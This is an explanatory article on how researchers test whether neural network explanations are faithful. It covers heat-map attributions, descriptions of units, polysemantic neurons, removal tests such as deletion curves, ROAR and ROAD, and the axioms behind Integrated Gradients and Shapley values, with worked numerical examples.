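# Testing the Faithfulness of Neural Network Explanations: Local Attributions and Global Explanations of Units

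## What do local and global explanations claim?

A neural network is a function that turns numbers into other numbers. Its input might be the brightness values of a photograph's pixels or numerical codes for the words in a sentence. The network applies layers of simple arithmetic to the input and produces scores, such as how strongly the photograph counts as a dog or how likely each word is to come next. The constants in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on examples, so no programmer wrote the rules that the network follows. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI, try to describe those rules after training. Their explanations can look plausible and still be wrong, so the field also needs tests of whether an explanation agrees with what the network computes.

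A *local attribution* marks which parts of one input led the network to one output, for example which pixels of a photograph produced a high score for "dog". A *global explanation* describes what a unit, meaning a part of the network, responds to in general. Researchers have put more effort into testing local attributions than global explanations, especially descriptions of neurons, as Kopf, Bommer and colleagues noted in *CoSy* (2024).

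### Units and activations

The most familiar unit is a neuron. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation* for that input. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use *unit* more broadly, to mean any part of a network that gives one number per input.

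The wider notion of a unit also includes channels and directions in activation space. In many image networks, a channel is the grid of numbers produced by running the same small calculation at every position of the image. Kopf and colleagues average the grid to get a single activation, so a strong response in one corner can give the same number as a faint response everywhere. A direction in activation space is a weighted sum of the neurons in one layer, such as 0.6 times one neuron minus 0.3 times another.

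A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer of the first. For each input, it receives the layer's activations as a list h and approximates them as a sum, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the lists d₁, d₂ and so on stay fixed and the multipliers z depend on the input. The sum usually has many more terms than the layer has neurons, but training pushes nearly all the multipliers to zero on any one input, so only a few terms contribute to the sum. Each multiplier, called a feature, is one number per input and therefore a unit. Researchers hope that each feature will track a single nameable thing, which single neurons often do not. Whether a particular feature does so has to be tested, as it does for a neuron.

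### A score for each part of one input

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write a local attribution as a vector φ(f, x), which has one score for each part of the input x. The function f being explained can be the network's final score for a class or the activation of a unit inside the network. For text, *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives the example of the review "great food", where an attribution for the class "positive" might score "great" higher than "food". For images, people usually draw the scores over the photograph as a heat map.

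Assigning credit to parts of an input requires a comparison. Most methods in this family divide up the difference f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is a baseline such as an all-black image, a blurred copy or an average input. Changing the baseline can change the scores even when the network and the photograph stay the same. The vector of scores describes only x and doesn't imply anything about other photographs.

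### A prediction for inputs nobody has looked at

For Oikarinen and colleagues, the goal of explaining a unit is a human-readable approximation of u(x), the function from input to activation. The explanation should cover both which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. A reader who has it should be able to predict u(x), at least roughly, on new inputs from a stated distribution.

Explanations of this kind come in three common forms. One is feature visualization, an image that a computer optimizes to make the activation as high as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes a procedure that starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that strongly activates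 the unit but does not resemble a photograph. Practitioners therefore penalize abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, or require the activation to stay high when the image is slightly shifted or rotated. The method is attractive because it helps separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. A photograph of a dog also contains grass and a leash, which may have no effect on the unit, whereas optimization adds what raises the activation, along with whatever the constraints introduce.

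Top-activating examples are simpler to get. Researchers run a dataset through the network, sort the inputs by the unit's activation, and show the top nine or so. These are real inputs, but they show only the extreme end of the unit's range.

A text description is a word, a phrase or a sentence. Early methods chose from a fixed list of labels, later ones combined labels with logical operators, and more recent ones generate free-form text. Researchers score these descriptions in many ways, which do not always agree. Text has a practical advantage over pictures because a reader can compare it directly with a new input. With an optimized image or nine photographs, the reader first has to guess the rule, and the guess can be wrong. *Feature Visualization* gives the example of unit 143 in one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet. A single optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, which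 suggests the top of a dog's head. When the optimization also rewarded differences among several images, some of the results had no eyes, and fur texture became the better guess. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, including a spoon whose texture and color resembled dog fur.

The words "from a stated distribution" matter because a description that predicts a neuron's activations well on one collection of text can be useless on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) listed the top-activating sentences for neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs in text from the website Quora, and to events with dates in text from Wikipedia. Its top sentences from a collection of novels fit neither pattern. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the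 neurons' top-ten lists, against 14 percent of random lists, so the patterns were not just wishful reading. Across four text collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, though this average is rough because the study annotated only 25 neurons.

"Global explanation" has two other established meanings, neither of which concerns a unit. One is a simple model that imitates the whole network. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) describes the usual method, training a decision tree on the network's predictions and reading rules off the tree, and warns that ordinary trees are too inaccurate to be useful mimics except on very small problems. Agreement between the tree and the network is called fidelity, as in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026). In this tradition, local and global explanations differ only in the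 size of the region that the simple model must fit. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a local explanation on a small ball around one input and a global one on the whole region where people mean to use the network. The other meaning is feature importance averaged over a dataset. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula, Iⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ |φᵢⱼ|, which averages the absolute values of feature j's local attributions over m inputs. The result ranks the model's inputs (income above age, perhaps) but not its hidden units. Because the formula drops the signs, a feature can rank first even if it raises some predictions and lowers others.

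### Faithful and convincing are different properties

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. Since this "reasoning" is arithmetic, a workable definition of faithfulness is agreement between the explanation and what the network computes. An attribution should match the computation on a single input, while an explanation of a unit should match the unit's activations across a distribution of inputs.

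An explanation can be faithful to a model without matching human judgment, and vice versa. Poerner and colleagues point to the surname Kolstad, which appears 13 times in a well-known collection of newsgroup posts, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A network that sorts posts by topic has probably learned to associate the name with electronics. One attribution method marked "Kolstad" as relevant, but the human annotator did not. Grading the method by its agreement with the annotator would therefore count a probably faithful score as an error. The more dangerous case is an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction.

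A useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful either. The same paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at knowing when to trust the model, even though every heat map would be false. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not include people's judgments of an explanation's quality. This is consistent with defining a global explanation by what a reader can predict from it, because the reader's prediction is checked against the network's actual activation.

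They also argue against classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simpler than the network must lose information, so one can always find an input on which the two differ. Asking how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, is more useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) keeps this graded view and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation, since otherwise passing it is no evidence of faithfulness.

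### A unit for dogs or cars

Suppose a unit computes the larger of two scores, u(x) = max(D(x), C(x)), where D is a dog score and C is a car score. For simplicity, both scores are weighted sums of pixel brightness, so an all-black image scores zero on each. The dataset holds 10,000 photographs, including 500 of dogs and 500 of cars. The unit's activation is between 6 and 10 on dog photographs, between 5 and 8 on car photographs, and below 1 on all others.

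On one dog photograph D is 9 and C is 0.5, so the activation is 9. An attribution method called Integrated Gradients gradually brightens the black image into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect along the way. D is larger than C throughout, so each pixel's share is its brightness times its weight in D, and the shares add up to 9. The heat map highlights the dog. On a car photograph where C is 7, the same calculation uses the weights in C, and the heat map highlights the car. Both attributions are right, and they do not conflict because each explains the activation on only one photograph.

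Next, someone looks at the nine images that activate the unit most strongly. If at least nine dog photographs score above 8, all nine images show dogs, and "dog detector" is the natural label. The label fits all nine images but is wrong as a general claim. It predicts almost no activation on 500 car photographs where the unit's activation is 5 to 8, and those are half of all the photographs that activate it. Studying the nine images more closely would not have revealed the error, because none of them shows a car. The same label would still predict the unit's activation well on a collection of pet photographs.

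*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) argues that many local explanations together can represent a model's global structure. More attributions could have exposed the mistake here if they were sampled from the whole dataset, because some of the heat maps would then be on cars, but a thousand correct attributions on dog photographs would not have exposed it. Even with the right sample, someone would still have to generalize from the highlighted wheels and windows to "car", a step that no single attribution contains.

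Units like this exist and are called *polysemantic*. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no subtle feature common to all three. In the same network they found a clean car detector whose signal the next layer spreads over neurons that mostly detect dogs. (A real neuron adds up its inputs instead of taking a maximum, but the difference hardly shows on photographs with only a dog or only a car.) Language models have polysemantic neurons too. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, group a neuron's activations by meaning before describing it, and report that the resulting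 descriptions track activation significantly better than those written in a single pass.

A correct general description of the unit, such as "dogs and cars, dogs somewhat more strongly", does not reveal which pixels mattered in any one photograph. Suppose one version of the unit computes its dog score entirely from muzzles and another entirely from fur, and every dog in the dataset shows both in the same proportion. The two versions can then have identical activations on every photograph, and the description is equally correct for both. But the correct heat map for a dog photograph highlights the muzzle for one version and the fur for the other.

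A photograph of a dog beside a car shows the gap more clearly. Let D be 8 and C be 7, so that the activation is 8, as high as one would expect from the description. Blacking out only the dog lowers the activation to 7, while blacking out only the car leaves it at 8. Removing one object at a time therefore gives the dog a score of 1 and the car a score of 0. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, instead averages what each object adds over the two orders in which they could enter the picture. The dog adds 8 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, and the car adds 7 or 0, so the dog gets 4.5 and the car gets 3.5. Sarpong and Commey hold that no attribution method is free of assumptions. These two sets of scores measure different things about the same photograph, and the general description provides neither measure.

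## Does removing the highlighted features change the output?

If a heat map has found the pixels behind a high score for "dog", destroying those pixels should lower the score more than destroying others would. Many tests of local attributions use this idea. None of them depends on people's judgments of the heat map, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of tests of faithfulness.

### Deletion and insertion curves

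Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a pair of tests called deletion and insertion. Deletion works on one photograph at a time:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Set the highest-ranked batch to zero, which is black, and run the damaged photograph through the network.
3. Record the probability of the class that the network originally predicted.
4. Black out the next batch and record again, until the whole image is black.
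5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

In deletion, a good ranking makes the probability drop early, so a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues' own attribution method, darkens random regions of the image thousands of times and credits the pixels that were visible when the probability was high. With ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and photographs from the ImageNet collection, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for the older method Grad-CAM. Its good deletion score is perhaps unsurprising, because that test also blacks out regions.

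In the photograph of a dog beside a car, the unit's activation was the larger of a dog score of 8 and a car score of 7. If each object fills half the frame, blacking out the dog first gives activations of 8, 7 and 0, and an area under the deletion curve of 5.5. Blacking out the car first gives 8, 8 and 0, and an area of 6. The lower area correctly favors ranking the dog first. Earlier, removing one object at a time gave the dog and car scores of 1 and 0, while the Shapley value gave them 4.5 and 3.5. Both methods rank the dog first, so both get an area of 5.5. The curve depends only on the order of the pixels, so a heat map with the right order scores well even if its magnitudes are wildly wrong.

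For text, researchers more often report two simpler numbers, which Sarpong and Commey trace to DeYoung and colleagues. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the prediction after removing the top-ranked words, and *sufficiency* is the drop after keeping only those words.

### A damaged photograph is unlike the training data

Blacking out parts of a photograph produces an image unlike the ordinary photographs the network was trained on. If the network's score for "dog" then falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the strangeness of the image. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that restoring an oval patch of pixels onto a plain canvas can lead a classifier to predict "balloon", so their insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image instead. They did not use blurring for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

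In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average color. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 percent to 0.5 percent, but a new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Much of the information needed to classify the photographs therefore remained, and most of the drop came from the mismatch between the altered photographs and the original network's training data.

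The results also depend on the choice of fill. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with different fills, including black, average color, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed substantially from one fill to another. They also proved that this happens in a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. Setting pixel i to zero changes the output by wᵢxᵢ, whereas adding noise changes it by wᵢ times the noise, regardless of the pixel's brightness. Suppose one pixel has weight 2 and brightness 0.1, and another has weight 1 and brightness 0.9. Blacking them out shifts the output by 0.2 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 shifts it by an average of 1 and 0.5, so the first pixel matters more. For linear models, black fill makes Integrated Gradients, RISE and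 two related methods optimal, while uniform noise makes plain gradients optimal. Neither result is wrong, since the two fills test different properties of the same model, but someone who wants a particular method to win can choose the fill that favors it.

Picard and colleagues found that insertion's ranking of methods changed much less than deletion's across 11 fills and 14,000 explanations, but they don't count this in insertion's favor. About 80 percent of the area under an insertion curve accumulates while the image is still far from anything in the training data, so the score mostly reflects how quickly a feature ranking brings the image closer to that data. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for much the same reason, and adds that deletion favors sharp heat maps while insertion favors spread-out ones.

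Picard and colleagues found that none of the common fills they tested both removed the information and kept the image close to the training data. Their proposed method, which borrows from feature visualization, optimizes an image until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are all zero, then uses that image as the fill. This balances the two goals better, but makes the test depend on one more optimization.

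### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues instead let a network adapt to the missing pixels by training it on altered images. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), computes a heat map for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked fraction of pixels in each image with the average color. It then trains a new network of the same design, from random starting weights, on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. If the heat maps highlight the informative pixels, accuracy should fall sharply.

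They ran ROAR with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), removing 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the pixels. They compared 18 attribution methods and trained five networks for every setting. They also included two controls that did not use the network, a random ranking of pixels and a filter that ranks pixels by how close they are to an edge.

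The basic methods were the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients. The plain gradient measures how much the class score responds to a small change in each pixel. Guided backpropagation computes a similar quantity but discards negative signals along the way. The other methods combined 15 heat maps, each made from a noisy copy of the photograph. SmoothGrad averages them, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. The table below shows the retrained networks' accuracy, in percent, with 90 percent of the pixels removed. The last three rows are based on the plain gradient.

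| Ranking of pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge filter | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

All three basic methods did worse than random, though not always when fewer pixels were removed. With 10 percent of the pixels removed from Birdsnap, guided backpropagation lowered accuracy to 58.47 percent, compared with 60.11 for random. SmoothGrad did even worse than the plain gradient. On Birdsnap, removing the 90 percent of pixels it ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than two points. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than everything else. Squaring a single heat map, without any averaging, made the basic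 methods slightly better than random. Squaring discards the sign of a score, so this suggested that pixels with strongly negative scores also carry information.

### Two features with the same information

ROAR solves the problem of unfamiliar images by testing a different network from the one the heat maps describe. This is a drawback whenever two features carry the same information.

Suppose a dataset has three yes-or-no features. Features x₁ and x₂ always equal the label, x₃ is a coin flip, and half the labels are "yes". The trained network outputs x₁ and ignores the other two, so the correct attribution gives all the credit to x₁. If we remove x₁ from the training and test data and retrain, the new network learns to use x₂, and accuracy stays at 100 percent. An attribution that wrongly gives all the credit to x₂ gets the same result. Testing without retraining would distinguish the two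 attributions, because removing x₁ lowers the original network's accuracy to 50 percent, while removing x₂ doesn't change it.

ROAR can even rate a wrong attribution above the correct one when the test removes two features instead of one. The correct attribution leaves x₂ and x₃ tied at zero. If a coin flip breaks the tie for the whole dataset, x₂ remains half the time and the expected accuracy is 75 percent. If an attribution splits the credit between x₁ and x₂, the test removes both and accuracy falls to 50 percent, which ROAR scores as better even though x₂ has no effect on the network being explained.

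Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that redundancy can hide a drop in accuracy. They recommended measuring at several fractions, since a sudden fall would reveal that the last copy of the information had been removed. This can show that a redundant group exists, but not which member of it the original network used. They also excluded models that ignore some of their inputs, and argued that deep networks are different because every feature can contribute to the output. It is doubtful that this argument justifies the test for photographs. They found that a random tenth of the pixels is enough for 63.53 percent accuracy, so photographs are highly redundant, and a network that can use every pixel need not use them in proportion to the information they carry. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as measuring how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, more than how well it explains a particular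 trained model.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) illustrates this with a two-feature example. The features x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips, and the label equals x₁. Some networks rely on x₁, while others mistakenly rely on x₂. A faithful heat map should highlight the feature the network relies on. But a map that always highlights x₁, regardless of the network, gets a better ROAR score, because removing x₁ always removes the information needed to predict the label.

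### What the shape of the hole gives away

The positions of the removed pixels can also leak information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) noted that a retrained network can use the locations of missing pixels as cues, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues measured this leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022). For example, suppose a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method highlights the object, the test blanks it out, and the retrained network learns to look for the blank. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the test gives the method a bad score even though it highlighted the right pixels.

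To test whether this happens in practice, they trained networks on the masks alone. Each mask was a black-and-white picture showing which pixels an attribution method had selected, with no pixel values from the photograph. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, some of these networks reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on the full pictures.

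Their analysis splits the information that a damaged image x′ carries about its class C, given the mask M:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left-hand side largely determines the accuracy that retraining can reach. The test should measure I(x′; C | M), the information about the class in the surviving pixels once the mask is known. The term I(M; C) is the information about the class in the mask alone. The subtracted term offsets this only if the mask is hard to recover from the damaged image. When every removed pixel has the same gray value, recovering the mask is trivial, so the subtracted term is zero and the score reflects all of I(M; C).

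The remedy is to fill in the missing pixels in a way that is hard to detect. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbors, with weight 1/6 for the direct neighbors and 1/12 for the diagonal ones. Since neighbors may be missing too, they solve a system of linear equations for all missing pixels at once, then add a little noise. They then checked whether eight attribution methods would rank the same way when the most important pixels were removed first as when the least important were removed first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a constant fill and retraining, which is almost no agreement, and 0.61 with the new fill.

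The new fill also made retraining nearly unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were, up from 0.15 and 0.09. The final version, called Remove and Debias (ROAD), therefore skips retraining and took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. Skipping retraining also means that the network being tested is again the one the heat maps describe. However, a fill computed from neighboring pixels restores some of the information the test was meant to remove, and agreement between the two removal orders shows that the test is consistent but doesn't establish that it is correct.

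Song and colleagues found a distortion that remains in both tests. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, they compared two ways of choosing which pixels to remove without using the network. Removing a random, scattered half of the pixels left a retrained network with 70.99 percent accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle covering half of the image left it with 28.15 percent. With 90 percent of the pixels removed, accuracy was 61.95 and 5.33 percent, respectively. Scattered missing pixels are easier to fill in from their surroundings than one large missing block.

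This makes ROAR's most quoted results harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread widely over the image. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the shape of the removed regions. Song and colleagues tested this by blurring heat maps before ranking the pixels. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. An earlier hint of the same effect appeared in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where smoothing one method's heat maps brought its ROAR score level with those of two better-scoring methods.

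### Pixels that count against a class

ROAR's results conflict with the theory behind methods such as Integrated Gradients. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (AAAI 2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues attribute much of this conflict to what they call the *Sign issue*.

Suppose wings appear in photographs of both airplanes and birds, and the network treats them as evidence for "airplane" and therefore against "bird". In an airplane photograph, the wings get a high positive score, so ROAR removes them. In a bird photograph, they get a negative score and rank last, so ROAR leaves them in. Wings now appear only in the bird photographs, and the retrained network uses them to identify birds. Cai and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the removal makes such shared features more informative. This can happen even if the heat maps are entirely correct. It also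 helps explain why squaring the scores had improved ROAR results, since a squared score ranks strong negative evidence near the top.

Parts of an object can get negative attributions even when they raise the raw score for the object's class. Networks usually convert raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. If a patch of pixels raises the raw score for "bird" a little but raises the scores for the other classes more, the probability of "bird" goes down. The patch's attribution for that probability should then be negative.

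Their simplest fix is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores, but they prefer to reverse the test by keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest. A good heat map should then leave accuracy high. Hooker and colleagues had already tried the reversed test and found that it barely distinguished between the methods. It also does not solve the redundancy problem, because in the three-feature example, a network retrained on x₂ alone does as well as one retrained on x₁ alone.

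Cai and colleagues also make a change that matters more here, which is to freeze all layers except the last and retrain only that one, on a tenth of the training images. In the three-feature example, if the frozen layers discard x₂, the last layer cannot learn to use it, and only the attribution that credits x₁ does well. But if the frozen layers pass x₂ along and only the original last layer did not use it, the test fails again. They estimate that retraining only the last layer can be 100 times faster than retraining the whole network.

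Their summary score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-ranked pixels and one for removing them. Larger is better, and a useless ranking scores about zero. On three small datasets, the average scores over five repetitions were 72.48, 20.03 and 21.67 for Integrated Gradients; 39.48, 5.24 and 0.92 for SmoothGrad; and 26.01, −1.44 and −0.41 for the plain gradient. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored 21.50, and a version averaged over noisy copies scored 30.07. With Swin-T, a transformer, the noisy version scored 30.05, but ordinary Integrated Gradients scored only 3.31.

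One explanation they offer for the collapse is that features can cancel each other out. If f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂)², the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0), both features rise at the same rate along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. The output stays at zero along this path, and both features get a score of zero, even though removing either one alone would change the output to 1.

Their argument for the new test is somewhat circular. They expected Integrated Gradients to win on theoretical grounds, and they count its win on the small datasets as support for the test. They expected this partly because Integrated Gradients uses an explicit baseline, the same one that the test uses to fill in removed pixels. But Picard and colleagues had shown that matching a method to the fill can by itself put that method on top. The Sign issue still stands, because its proof does not depend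 on which method ought to win, but the claim that the new scores rank methods correctly is much less secure.

### Removing words from a prompt

Researchers have also applied these tests to language models, where the same problems arise. Deleting a word from a prompt can leave an ungrammatical sentence, much as removing pixels leaves holes in a photograph. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which applied deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency to six models, notes that many implementations replace the word with a placeholder to keep the length stable.

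*ICE* (2026) found that changing only the way words were removed moved faithfulness scores by as much as 44 percentage points. When compared with randomized baselines, 18 of 56 English setups that deleted words were "anti-faithful", which apparently means that the highlighted words mattered less than randomly chosen ones. ROAR had found the same for photographs, but *ICE* did no retraining that could explain the result. *ICE* also tried replacing the removed words with words from similar text. This keeps the sentence natural, but the replacements may preserve part of the signal and make a faithful attribution look worse than it is. Picard and colleagues faced the same trade-off with pixels.

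When a model writes a whole answer, there is no single output to plot, and recent tests handle this differently. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) includes a version for classification tasks that removes 5 percent of the words at a time and records how often the predicted class flips, so a larger area under the deletion curve is now better. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, tracks the average per-word likelihood of the model's original answer as parts of the input are removed. It then rescales the curve and, for deletion, prevents it from rising. This makes curves easier to compare, but the score misses cases where removing a highlighted part makes the original answer more likely, which would be a good reason to distrust the attribution.

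Two papers can easily report "faithfulness" and mean different things, because so many versions are in use. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) translates eight such criteria into a common notation, but the operations still differ. One swaps in baseline values, another deletes words, and a third restores pixels onto a blurred copy. They all change the input and observe the output. *ICE* calls this behavioral faithfulness and separates it from claims about the network's internal workings, which would require other experiments, such as switching off units.

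## What do axioms and randomization checks rule out?

A bad score on a removal test can come from the attribution method, the network, or the damaged input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) could not think of an experiment that told these causes apart, so in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* they argued from axioms, properties that any sensible attribution ought to have. One counterexample is enough to show that a method violates an axiom. Other researchers ran experiments that damaged the network instead of the input. If a heat map stays the same after the network's weights are scrambled, it did not reflect what the network had learned.

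### Axioms for dividing up an output

The *sensitivity* axiom requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input x and the baseline x′ differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The plain gradient violates this axiom. For example, the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. With an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, x accounts for the whole change in output, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Guided backpropagation can fail for the same reason. A companion axiom, often called *dummy*, requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on.

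*Implementation invariance* requires identical attributions for two networks whose outputs agree on every input, even if their internal calculations differ. Training can produce different weights for the same function, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought heat maps should not depend on which weights it happens to reach. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass the output score back through the network one layer at a time, violate the axiom. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, among those that satisfy it. Whether the axiom is desirable depends on the question, because an attribution that satisfies it can help explain an output but cannot show which of several possible internal calculations produced it.

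*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). A complete method always satisfies sensitivity, because when only one feature differs, its score must equal the difference in output. *Linearity* requires that if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, say 2f₁ + 3f₂, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Integrated Gradients satisfies all of these axioms. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far the feature moved:

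φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The gradient is x₂ for the first feature and x₁ for the second. A fraction α of the way along the line from the baseline to the input, the point is (2α, 3α), so the gradients are 3α and 2α. Their averages over the line are 1.5 and 1. Multiplying these by the distances 2 and 3 gives scores of 3 and 3, which sum to the output, 6. The simpler method *gradient times input* uses only the gradient at the end of the line. It gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, a total of 12, so it is not complete.

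Still, the two sixes match the effect of removing each feature alone. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 6 to 0, so gradient times input gives exactly that effect for this function. Completeness rules out this answer because the two effects overlap and therefore sum to 12 rather than 6. Completeness is a natural requirement when someone wants to divide up a number, such as an insurance premium (an example Sundararajan and colleagues mention), but it is less obviously right for finding out which features matter.

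The Shapley value also gives 3 and 3 here. The first feature to enter adds nothing and the second adds 6, so each feature averages 3 over the two orders. But the two methods can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller feature along the whole line, while the Shapley value splits the credit evenly. For the earlier photograph of a dog beside a car, Integrated Gradients gives the dog 8 and the car 0, while the Shapley value gives them 4.5 and 3.5. Both pairs sum to 8, and both methods satisfy every axiom so far. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

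They justified the straight line by also requiring the method to treat interchangeable features equally whenever those features have equal values. Other paths from the baseline to the input give complete methods too. For example, raising x₁ fully before x₂ gives the product's features scores of 0 and 6. But the straight line is the only single path that meets the added requirement. Methods that average over several paths, including the Shapley value, can meet it as well. The axioms leave the choice of baseline open. Moving the baseline to (1, 1) changes the product's scores to 2 and 3, which correctly sum to 6 − 1. The axioms therefore exclude several popular methods but do not determine which heat map is right for a given photograph.

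### The same score for opposite behavior

People often use attributions to predict what a small change would do. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or an auditor may want to know whether a network that reads X-rays responds to a watermark. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) quote a clinical-trial study that interpreted near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. They prove that such conclusions can be no better than guesses for any complete and linear method, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

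Two hypothetical loan models use only the credit score. Both give an approval score of 0.30 at a baseline credit score of 500 and 0.50 at the applicant's credit score of 600. In the first model, the approval score rises steadily, from 0.48 at 590 to 0.52 at 610. In the second, it climbs to 0.52 at 590, then falls to 0.48 at 610. Completeness gives the credit score an attribution of 0.20 in both models, but ten more points would raise the applicant's approval score under the first and lower it under the second. A bank probably wouldn't want the second model, but the attribution doesn't rule it out.

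The general proof works the same way, using a model whose output depends on only one feature. Linearity reduces that feature's attribution to its attribution in a one-feature model, and completeness then fixes it as the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. Neither quantity depends on the slope at x. Any behavior near x is therefore compatible with any attribution, because the function can be changed farther away, where some of the baseline lies, until the attribution reaches the desired value.

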